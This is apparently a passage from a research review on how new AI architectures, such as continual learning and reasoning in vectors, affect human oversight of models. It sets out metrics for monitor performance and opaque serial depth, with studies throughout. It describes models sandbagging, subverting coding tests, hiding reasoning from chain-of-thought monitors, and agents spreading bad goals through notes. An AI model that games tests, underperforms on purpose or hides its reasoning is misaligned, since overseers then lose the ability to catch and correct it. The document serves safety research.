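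A structural affordance isn't necessarily more informative than a contingent one. An overseer may learn less about a model's intentions from a complete log of commands than from a page of reasoning that the model wrote out of habit. The advantage of a structural affordance is that developers can choose to keep it. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends that developers, other things being equal, prefer architectures that require written reasoning for long chains of steps until interpretability methods offer similar insight. That would preserve the need to write while researchers work on a replacement, but it wouldn't ensure that the text stays legible.

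### How affordances depend on one another

Losing one affordance can weaken others that seem unrelated to it. Developers train probes on examples with known labels, and those labels often come from text. Duan's harmfulness probe, for instance, was trained on prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. Those labels describe what users wrote, so they would remain available if models stopped reasoning in words. Labels for deceptive intent could become harder to get, because labelling a false answer as a lie rather than a mistake requires evidence of what the model intended, and the model's written reasoning is an obvious source.

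Suppose, using invented figures, that reading a model's reasoning catches 80% of misconduct, that a probe catches 50%, and that their misses are independent. Together they miss 10% of misconduct (0.20 × 0.50), so d is 0.90. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, the probe alone should leave d at 0.50. But developers may then have to train the next probe on poorer labels, and if that probe catches only 30%, d falls to 0.30. Treating affordances as independent can therefore underestimate the damage from a change. Unreadable reasoning also undermines checks between methods. For example, Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether tools that read internals pick out the same words as important that a monitor does, which requires both readable reasoning and those tools.

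Testing also depends on readable reasoning. OpenAI measures "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. If a later model had the same thoughts but stopped writing them down, the measured rate would fall, and evaluators might wrongly conclude that the model had become less aware of being tested.

Monitoring a model in use depends on testing, because developers adjust their monitors using tests of the released model. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that if the model then changes, the tests and the monitors can fail together. A monitor might raise alarms about inputs that the system has learned to handle correctly and miss new kinds of failure.

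A model has a harder time evading oversight when overseers watch both its reasoning and its actions. Redwood Research points out that if they watch only its actions, the model could use its unread reasoning to plan actions that look innocent. If they watch only its reasoning, the model could misbehave in some obvious way that takes little thought.

### One change scored: a model that learns in use

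The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Suppose its architecture otherwise stays the same and each of 1,000 client companies has its own copy. In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that this kind of learning had not arrived at scale in frontier models and was probably still far off. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that it may be closer than commonly assumed.

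The scores are judgements, not measurements. A score of 0 means little direct effect, −1 means a loss that continuing work could largely repair, and −2 means the change removes what existing methods rely on.

Testing scores −2. People no longer use the weights that developers tested, and the assistant carries what it learns in one conversation into the next. Testers can reproduce a failure only if someone saved the weights as they were at the time. The assistant could also change in ways that matter for safety. In one of the Initiative's scenarios, users who object to refusals usually have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. Its original score for refusing harmful requests is then out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that developers would ideally test such a system after every update, but that this isn't feasible when updates are frequent and specific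 to each user.

Reading internals scores −1 because updates make probes unreliable, but developers can often repair the probes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept its threshold fixed when they updated the model. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a check on ranking alone would have missed the problem. In another case, the false-alarm rate fell by at least half, leaving the guardrail more permissive than its operators intended. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to the target in all nine cases from the first phase of the study.

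Larger losses of accuracy are possible. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes on one small model lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC (out of 100) after the model was briefly trained on refusals. Both studies examined separate updates. A model that learns every day would need continual repairs, and neither study shows how well those repairs would work over months.

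Reading the assistant's reasoning also scores −1. The architecture is unchanged, so the assistant still has to write out sufficiently long reasoning within a single answer. But updates can change its writing habits, and the weights can carry unwritten conclusions from one session to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a model can read from a memory that people can't read, process the contents further and write them back, its layers and the length of its text no longer limit its hidden reasoning. Weights that change in use could act as such a memory. Ordinary training also changes weights in ways people can't read, but developers can test the result before release.

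Keeping up scores −1. If each of the 1,000 copies updates once a day, the developer has 1,000 new versions to oversee every day. Reviewing a sample of them would help. The Initiative's proposed drift bounds would also help, by triggering a new evaluation whenever a copy moved too far from the version the developer tested. Those bounds would be hard to choose, because even a small change in the weights could matter a great deal.

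Correcting also scores −1. Staff can still stop the assistant, and they can restore an old version if they saved one, but doing so discards everything useful the assistant has learned since. If the fault developed gradually over several months, they may not know which version to restore.

Reading conduct scores 0 because separate software still records each command and the agents still send messages in text. Investigators could still see what the assistant did, though they might find it harder to explain a harmful command, since its cause could lie in thousands of earlier interactions.

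Learning in use may change the assistant's values. It could bring back behaviours that a developer had removed, according to an article in Lawfare. But the scores concern only oversight, so they would be the same if every update left the assistant's goals untouched.

The scores depend on how the assistant learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post, distinguishes bounded, legible updates from unbounded, inscrutable ones. If the assistant saved its lessons as text notes and kept its weights fixed, overseers could filter the notes, read them and delete a bad one without losing the rest. Correcting might then score 0, and testing might score −1 because the notes would still make each copy behave differently. But text notes are also easy for an agent to copy, so, according to the post, an agent with bad goals could spread those goals to other agents without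 stealing any weights.

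## How the effect on oversight is measured

The scores for the coding assistant were judgements, and researchers have four ways to replace them with numbers. They can check whether a monitor catches what a model did, calculate from the model's design how long it can compute without writing anything, test what it can do when it must answer immediately, or test how well it controls what it writes. Only the first comes close to measuring d, the chance that overseers catch misconduct in time. The other three measure conditions that make d more likely to be high or low.

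### Testing a monitor directly

To grade a monitor, a tester has to know what the model actually did. OpenAI researchers designed a set of tests to meet this requirement in a December 2025 paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, and released most of them the following April. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a chain of thought can be monitorable without containing every step. For example, a model may leave 2 × 2 = 4 out of a long multiplication, and a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the working.

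Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe the three types of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers run the same question many times with and without an addition to the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is A. If the hint changes the model's answers, a monitor should be able to tell this from the reasoning.
- In a process test, researchers set a problem that has only a few known routes to a solution, for example through a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence of one of them.
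- In an outcome-property test, researchers know something about the result by design. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes the tests, the model must have subverted the tests, and the monitor looks for signs of this.

The results go into a score called g-mean². The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. The score is their product:

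g-mean² = TPR × TNR

This product is the square of the two rates' geometric mean, which gives the metric its name. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0, although its plain accuracy would be 95% if only 5% of runs involved cheating. Flagging each run with 50% probability gives 0.25, so a score near 0.25 is no better than guessing.

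The product can't replace d. A monitor with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 also scores 0.72, but it misses 10% of the cheating instead of 20%, which halves the risk. To see how a change affects risk, a reader needs the TPR at a fixed rate of false alarms. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) uses a separate alarm threshold for each model, with a target of 5% false alarms on ordinary runs. Scores also depend on the monitor, and a better one could raise them without any change to the model, although *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of the evaluated model and not of the monitor.

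Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may have given the hinted answer anyway. Let p₀ be the rate of that answer without the hint and p₁ the rate with it. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, divide the monitor's flagging rate by R, the share of hinted answers that the hint accounts for, and cap the result at 1:

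R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

adjusted TPR = min(flagging rate / R, 1)

Suppose a model answers A in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 with it. The hint accounts for 30 of those 50 answers, so R is 0.6. If the monitor flags 24 of the 50, its flagging rate is 0.48 and its adjusted TPR is 0.8.

According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), this figure is only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches. Nobody can tell which 30 of the 50 answers the hint caused. The share is 0.8 if all 24 flags fall on those 30, but only 0.13 (4 out of 30) if 20 of the flags fall on answers the model would have given anyway. This assumes that the hint never moves the model away from A. More runs wouldn't close the gap, which disappears only when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

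Noise can also lower the score when monitorability hasn't changed. During one large reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Guan and colleagues found that the intervention had mostly stopped affecting the model. In most of the cases that still seemed to show an effect, wrong answers had risen by chance, so there was no influence for the monitor to detect. The researchers now use 60% of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. They report no score if too few questions show an effect. This correction replaced the apparent drop with a gap in the data from about step 600 of training. Any algorithmic change that makes a model less responsive to hints could produce the same apparent drop.

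The definition of a false positive can also distort the result. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), some models mentioned an explicit instruction in their reasoning but didn't act on it, and the monitor's flags on these runs counted as false positives. In one setting, the detection rate was 46 points higher when the influence was explicit rather than implicit, but g-mean², which runs from 0 to 1 and also penalizes false positives, was only 0.33 higher.

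A model might also score well without being informative. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) acknowledges that a model could get a perfect score on its measure by listing every attribute of a question as influential. The paper also studied only benign behaviour as a stand-in for dangerous behaviour, a limitation of any test built on harmless hints.

### What longer reasoning costs

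Engels and colleagues report that, in earlier work with these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that couldn't, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore make a model somewhat easier to monitor by using more computing power to produce longer chains.

In an invented example, a large model solves 70% of a set of tasks using 2,000 tokens per task, at a price of 10 units per thousand tokens. A smaller model also solves 70%, but uses 8,000 tokens per task at 3 units per thousand, so it costs 24 units per task instead of 20. If the smaller model's longer reasoning is easier to monitor, the extra 20% is a monitorability tax, which is the added cost or lost capability a developer accepts to make a system easier to monitor. If the monitor's true positive rate rises from 0.8 to 0.9 as a result, the number of missed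 cases halves. If it rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, the developer may prefer to spend the money on a better monitor.

Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better monitorability. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained models to reason more briefly. Where monitorability fell, the loss depended on how much a model had shortened its reasoning from its own starting point. One model could write more than another and still be much less monitorable. A developer would have to measure the smaller model's monitorability before deciding to accept the tax.

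### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step, can be calculated from a model's design, while all of the direct tests need a finished model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a circuit, a network of gates that each perform one simple operation. A gate may add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function to a single number. Each gate on a path counts as one step. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because gates can add pairs in parallel. Eight numbers, for example, become four sums, then two, then one.

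One small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces negative results with zero.

- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps: one to multiply and one to apply the function.
- The second takes 4: one to multiply, two to add four numbers and one to apply the function.
- The output takes 3: one to multiply and two to add.

To measure a language model's opaque serial depth, researchers first mark some points as readable, such as the prompt and every written token. For each readable point, they look for the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it from earlier readable points. The largest of these depths is the model's opaque serial depth. The size limit is needed because a giant table listing the right output for every input would be shallow, but its depth wouldn't reflect how much reasoning the model does.

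Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so researchers use the depth of a circuit that works as an upper bound. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, an automatic calculator gave 5,728 steps and a hand calculation gave 4,490.

Redwood Research published a different set of rules in September 2026. It lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several simple operations can merge into one step. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate depth as

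L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here d is the length of a vector, not the chance of detection. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and a maximum text of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Their detailed count is 1,954, less than half the hand calculation for the same model. Depths are therefore comparable only under the same rules. For models with secret designs, the researchers suggest reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

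The choice of what counts as readable can affect the result far more. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes a block of text by repeatedly revising the whole block, and it passes vectors as well as tokens from one revision to the next. Engels and colleagues calculated that its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, if those vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. They then limited the vectors to information about the few most likely tokens at each position, and the model did no worse on capability benchmarks. Most of those tokens were guesses at the final text. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, though they warn that the finding may not hold for models with other designs or training.

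Redwood's rules give the higher figure, because they go by a component's origin instead of by what researchers can extract from it. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- Its outputs began as imitations of material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The developer has not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
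- The developer has not directly changed the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data.

A developer can apply these conditions before training, but cannot yet test whether people understand the result. Under these conditions, however, a chain of thought that drifts into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring legible text but decided against it, partly because developers might then train the reasoning to look like clean English and make it less honest.

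Depth is an upper bound on hidden reasoning. The calculated number may be higher than the circuit's true depth, and the true depth limits how much reasoning the design allows, which may be more than the trained model does. A network with random weights has the same calculated depth as the finished model, although it can't reason at all. Some of the counted steps also have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps over its 61 layers. That operation uses no learned weights, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high depth as a flaw in their definition.

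The number is an upper bound only on chains of dependent steps, so a model can do a lot of work in parallel without adding depth. A low depth is also reassuring only if there is evidence that people can understand what the model writes.

### No-CoT capability

Sheffield and colleagues also consider measuring what a model can do without passing any information through a readable point. For today's models, this is called no-CoT capability, meaning what the model can do without writing any reasoning before it answers. Testers give the model a set of problems and compare its accuracy when it must answer immediately with its accuracy when it can write first. They can also report a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do by how long a person would need to do them.

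If a model solves 80% of a problem set with written reasoning and 30% without it, it needs the writing to solve about 50% of the problems. A monitor has a better chance of seeing the important reasoning on those problems. Unlike depth, the score without written reasoning depends on what the model has learned, so it can rise from one model to the next with no change in architecture. The discussion of stronger single passes covers the trend in these scores.

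The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is how hard testers work to get a model's best performance. A model may do badly because it doesn't try hard to answer immediately, or because it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Fine-tuning it on similar problems would reveal more of its ability but might also teach it new skills. Sheffield and colleagues know of no standard way to choose between underestimating a model's ability and inflating it through training. New architectures would make the choice harder, because it might be unclear what preparation would make a test fair.

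No-CoT capability is only a proxy for how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, because a model may still write out reasoning that it could have done silently. The proxy can also overstate how well monitoring works. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports monitoring failures on tasks where the model needed its written reasoning, so rationalisation after the fact can't always explain them. The cause of these failures is unknown.

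### CoT controllability

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is the share of trials in which a model's reasoning follows an instruction about its form or content, such as to avoid a certain word. A simple program can check for the word, so the score doesn't depend on a monitor's judgement. The tester should also check the answers, because a model that avoids the word by giving up on the problem hasn't shown that it can reason while hiding something.

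The score is only a proxy for the ability to evade a monitor. A low score could mean that a model didn't treat the instruction as applying to its reasoning. A high score doesn't show that the model could hide a plan, because the remaining text would also have to look like a plausible route to the answer.

A model that can hide its reasoning may not do so, so *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* measures ability and propensity separately. It gives models a side task and runs the same monitorability test twice, first without any instruction to hide and then with an explicit one. A low score reflects the model's propensity to omit evidence in the first case and its ability to reduce monitorability on demand in the second.

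Suppose one model scores 0.75 without the instruction and 0.30 with it, while another scores 0.45 both times. An overseer would learn more from the first model if it weren't trying to hide anything, but more from the second if both were trying to evade the monitor. Which model is easier to oversee therefore depends partly on the models' values, which the overseer is trying to find out.

### Comparing models of the same capability

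None of the four measures alone can show that an algorithm caused a change in oversight. OpenAI has published monitorability results for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but successive releases can differ in size, data, training and capability at once. To isolate the effect of an algorithmic change, researchers have to compare equally capable models with and without it, as they would to check whether it is value-neutral. Both models also need the same tasks, monitor and opportunity to write.

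The comparison between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 comes fairly close to isolating the effect of DiffusionGemma's new way of generating text, because the two models share a base architecture. It doesn't fully isolate that effect, because DiffusionGemma wrote less on every test and the researchers couldn't set the length of either model's reasoning. They also had to leave out several tests because at least one model barely responded to the intervention, or because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The two models' g-mean² scores were similar, which is evidence against a large loss of monitorability in DiffusionGemma.

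Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models to reason more briefly and compared the resulting versions with the originals. The training mostly preserved monitorability, except when it compressed the reasoning very heavily. This design rules out differences in architecture and original training as explanations, but the extra training often made the models' answers less consistent, so the versions differed in more than the length of their reasoning.

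Wang and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison. They took two small models from the Ouro family, which run the same layers repeatedly, and raised the number of repetitions from the default of four to six and eight. The weights and questions stayed the same, and the models solved about as many problems as before on most tasks. On logic questions, when the prompt told the smaller model to conceal a cue, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% at four repetitions to 41.8% at eight. Changes in the share of problems solved did not explain the changes in monitorability.

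Their score is the adjusted TPR alone, which doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 100%. The design isolates the effect of adding repetitions to a model that already has them, not the effect of building a repeating model instead of an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues found no systematic loss of monitorability when they compared repeating models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, but those models also differed in their training data and methods. To isolate the effect of building a repeating model, a developer would have to train both versions from the start on the same data and stop each at the same level of capability.

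## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

An ordinary transformer has to write out long reasoning because it can send a result back to its first layer only by sampling a word. A continuous-thought model instead feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, so it can take many steps, each depending on the one before, without writing anything. This is a form of latent reasoning, which means working through several steps in internal vectors instead of in text.

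The best-known early example is Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built it at Meta from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They argue that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet a model spends nearly the same computation on each.

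### How Coconut works

Coconut answers a question in four steps:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens latent mode. At the marker's position, the last layer produces a vector, h₁.
2. Instead of using h₁ to choose a word, the model takes h₁ as its input at the next position. It runs h₁ through all its layers, consulting the question through the KV cache, and produces h₂.
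3. It repeats this for a fixed number of vectors, which was six in the maths experiments.
4. A second marker closes latent mode, and the model writes its answer in words.

People have never written down their reasoning as vectors, so the model has no examples to imitate. Hao and colleagues therefore started with written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors in stages. Suppose a solution has three steps: 3 × 8 = 24, 24 − 4 = 20 and 20 / 2 = 10. The model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first step, and the model writes only the other two. Then four vectors replace the first two steps, and finally six vectors replace all three, so the model writes only the answer.

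At each stage, the model is trained only to predict the text that remains, so the vectors have to help with that prediction but don't have to encode the deleted sentence. This might let the model find better ways to represent a problem. It also means that nothing in the training keeps the vectors close to human language.

The table gives the share of problems that each version of GPT-2 solved. GSM8k contains school maths problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about which categories a thing belongs to, and ProsQA has more lines of reasoning that don't lead to the answer.

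| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, with identical pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Coconut did worse than written reasoning on maths, though it used a combined total of about 8 vectors and tokens per problem instead of 25 tokens. It did much better on ProsQA, but so did the model with pause tokens, which carry no intermediate results, so the staged training seems to explain most of that gain.

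A later test supports this. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) cut the vector reasoning short and found that models almost always gave the same answers to the logic puzzles, often even with no vectors. They also trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in vectors. On the puzzles, immediate answers and vector reasoning scored within half a percentage point of each other. On GSM8k, reasoning in words scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher than reasoning in vectors.

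### How much longer the hidden chain becomes

If a model has L layers and takes k vector steps, the longest chain of computation it can carry out without writing is roughly L × k layers. A 60-layer model that takes 10 vector steps has a hidden chain of about 600 layers (660 counting the final pass, which produces the first word of the answer), compared with 60 for an ordinary 60-layer model. With 10,000 vector steps, the chain would reach 600,000 layers, as long as the chain an ordinary model gets by writing 10,000 tokens, but a monitor would have no intermediate text to read.

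Sheffield and colleagues apply the same rule to opaque serial depth, multiplying the depth of one forward pass by the number of latent steps. They count Coconut's vectors as unreadable because they are a new kind of output and training can reshape them directly, which it can't do with sampled words.

By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 steps. Ten vector steps would raise Gemma 3 1B's depth from 1,954 to about 19,500. Coconut was much shallower. It used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, so six vectors gave a hidden chain of roughly 72 layers, not much more than a single pass through a large current model. Experiments on Coconut therefore can't show what a model would do with thousands of hidden steps.

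*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes latent methods that produce vectors one at a time, as Coconut does, from those that refine a whole set together. In the second kind, the length of the hidden chain depends on the number of rounds of refinement, not the number of vectors.

### Why a vector can carry more than a word

A token drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. A vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* ("neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in vectors) quotes a version of this calculation from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which puts the possible gain at over 1,000 times. These figures are capacities, and a trained model may use only a small part of them. An ordinary model also keeps its earlier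 vectors in the KV cache, so the 16.6-bit limit applies only to what can return to the first layer.

The model loses information twice when it writes a word. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* explains that the model first compresses the vector into a probability for each word, then discards most of those probabilities by sampling one word. Suppose a puzzle has four possible first moves and the model gives them similar probabilities. If the model reasons in words, it has to name one of them, whereas a vector could represent all four.

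Hao and colleagues think Coconut explores several paths before choosing one. In one puzzle, they made the model switch to words after its first vector and measured the probability of each next move. The most likely move had a probability of 0.33. After the second vector, the model gave 0.87 to a move on a different branch, which looks like the result of such a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results count against this explanation, since a model that gives the same answer without the vectors doesn't need to search with them. It may still do some searching when it has them, or while it reads the question.

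### Why the training is hard to scale

When developers train an ordinary model on a 1,000-token solution, they already have every token, so the hardware can process all the positions at once. A model that reasons in vectors has to finish each vector before it can start the next. Hao and colleagues needed n + 1 passes, one after another, to train with n vectors. That is manageable for six vectors, but 1,000 would take 1,001 passes. The KV cache avoids repeating computations, but the passes still have to run in order.

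Recent designs try to avoid training token by token. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) adds a path that carries a vector from a high layer at one token to the next token, while the model still writes words as usual. Training this path exactly would require processing the whole text one token at a time, so the paper uses an approximation that works on many positions in parallel. At several model sizes, it reports better results than ordinary transformers of equal depth trained with the same amount of compute. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) also feeds a hidden vector forward as the model writes, and replaces sequential training with several passes over all positions.

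The oversight problem could be harder to notice in these designs, because the model still writes a normal-looking chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues point out that writing tokens alongside the vectors doesn't shorten the hidden chain, which can run through the vectors for the whole length of the text. A model trained with only a few passes may not learn to use a chain that long, but its architecture allows it.

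Reinforcement learning is a further obstacle because it relies on token probabilities. *SLPO* (2026) explains that a plain vector step has no probability to raise, because the same input always produces the same vector. Some methods avoid this problem by using mixtures of word embeddings or by adding new components to the network. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) cites one method, Latent-SFT, that outperformed fine-tuning on written reasoning while using shorter traces. But reinforcement learning produced much of the recent improvement in written reasoning, and vector reasoning can't yet use it as easily.

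### Monitoring a model that reasons in vectors

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much overseers lose when the written reasoning disappears. In its intervention test, the model answered with and without a hint, which was a user's remark suggesting the correct answer. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to work out whether the model had relied on it. The model counted as relying on the hint if its answer was different without it.

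Using correct hints made the test harder. The models rarely arrived at a particular wrong answer by themselves, so a monitor could have detected reliance on a wrong hint just by checking whether the answer matched it. A match with a correct hint is weaker evidence of reliance, because the model might have solved the problem without the hint.

All the models came from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. One version answered immediately, another reasoned in words, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned through six vectors. CODI learns to match the internal state that a version reasoning in words has just before it answers. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector. On GSM8k without hints, written reasoning solved 61.9% of problems, SIM-CoT 56.1%, CODI 55.5% and immediate answers 25.5%. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions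 about everyday knowledge, written reasoning scored lowest, at 62.9%.

Some of the original models hardly used the hints, and on maths the hints made both vector models less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained every version to exploit the hints, saving copies that exploited them at different rates. The training barely changed accuracy without hints, and the final copies were more than 93% accurate with hints.

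Some monitors were language models that read the visible text, either with a prompt alone or after training on labelled examples. Others were language models that read the vectors after they had been turned into words by SIM-CoT's decoder or the logit lens, which lists the words each vector would most strongly predict. The rest were probes that read the model's activations as it gave its answer. The table gives each monitor's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged over the saved copies. SVAMP and SIQA are new datasets, not used to train the monitors. The GSM8k and ECQA figures come from subtracting the reported change from the score on the new dataset, so rounding may affect the last digit.

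| Model | Monitor | GSM8k (maths) | SVAMP (new maths) | ECQA (questions) | SIQA (new questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Prompted reader | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning | Trained reader | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Trained reader, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Trained reader, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
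| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Trained reader, decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Immediate answer | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

On maths, written reasoning helped because a model that relied on a hint often visibly contradicted its last calculation, for example by calculating 80 and then answering 60. This happened in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. Translating CODI's vectors with the logit lens recovered most of written reasoning's advantage, and a probe did about as well.

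On everyday questions, a model could easily write a plausible argument for whatever answer the hint suggested. The corresponding mismatch rates were 26% and 7%, and reading the reasoning gave an AUC of only 0.68. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from random examples, which created more mismatches, the AUC rose to 0.82.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words or vectors. Their results support this for their setup, but the best alternative to reading the text was a probe, which needs labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. They could label every case because they ran each question with and without the hint. An overseer looking for an unfamiliar kind of misconduct has no such labels. The prompted reader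 had no training on hints, yet it reached 0.88 on maths from the written reasoning, and no monitor without labelled examples performed comparably on the vector models. The probes for the vector models also lost accuracy on new questions, with SIM-CoT's falling almost to chance.

The study covers one small base model, short problems and a habit that the researchers had trained into the model. With 16 layers and six vectors, Llama's hidden chain is about 96 layers long, so the results don't show whether a probe could follow a plan thousands of steps long.

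### Could vectors be easier to interpret?

Vector reasoning might eventually help overseers. Written reasoning may become unreliable anyway, because training a model to give polished answers can also change how it writes its thoughts. Vectors look nothing like answers, so this training might affect them less. Each vector also replaces a whole step, so a good interpretability tool might find a complete thought in one place instead of piecing it together from many words that influence one another. But a vector with room for a complete thought also has room for several at once, which weakens this argument.

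Studies of small models provide some evidence that reasoning in vectors can be interpreted. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a model that solved three-step maths problems with six vectors, and found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered the expected solution from the vectors in 65–93% of the problems that models answered correctly. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the geometry of the vectors closely resembles that of written reasoning. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) found that probes could detect misaligned reasoning in the vectors of a continuous-thought model.

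SIM-CoT comes closest to a direct test of the argument, because its training ties each vector to one written step. Ferreira and colleagues found that its decoder didn't improve the monitor's detection on either task, though it should have given the monitor a clear advantage if compressing a step into one vector made the step easy to read. On everyday questions, the decoder produced nearly the same sentence whatever the topic. Asked where the US gold reserve is, the model answered correctly, but its decoded vectors included "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". The probes' success doesn't support the argument either, because they worked at least as well on the model that answered immediately, which had no intermediate vectors to read.

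The recovery of expected solutions is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe already knew the right working and could search for particular numbers. They also developed a method that doesn't need the solution in advance, and it found a verified line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This matters because an overseer most needs an explanation when a model has done something unexpected. Engels and colleagues add that heavy reinforcement learning on results could make vectors much harder to interpret, and the small models in these studies have had little or none.

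### Distance from frontier use

Published continuous-thought models remain far smaller than frontier models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Coconut and CODI on models of up to 4 billion parameters, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* describes its 8-billion-parameter models as large-scale. There is no public evidence that a frontier model replaces long written reasoning with a chain of vectors. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, these models cannot run even ten vector steps in a row unless the forward pass for each step is much shallower than GPT-4's.

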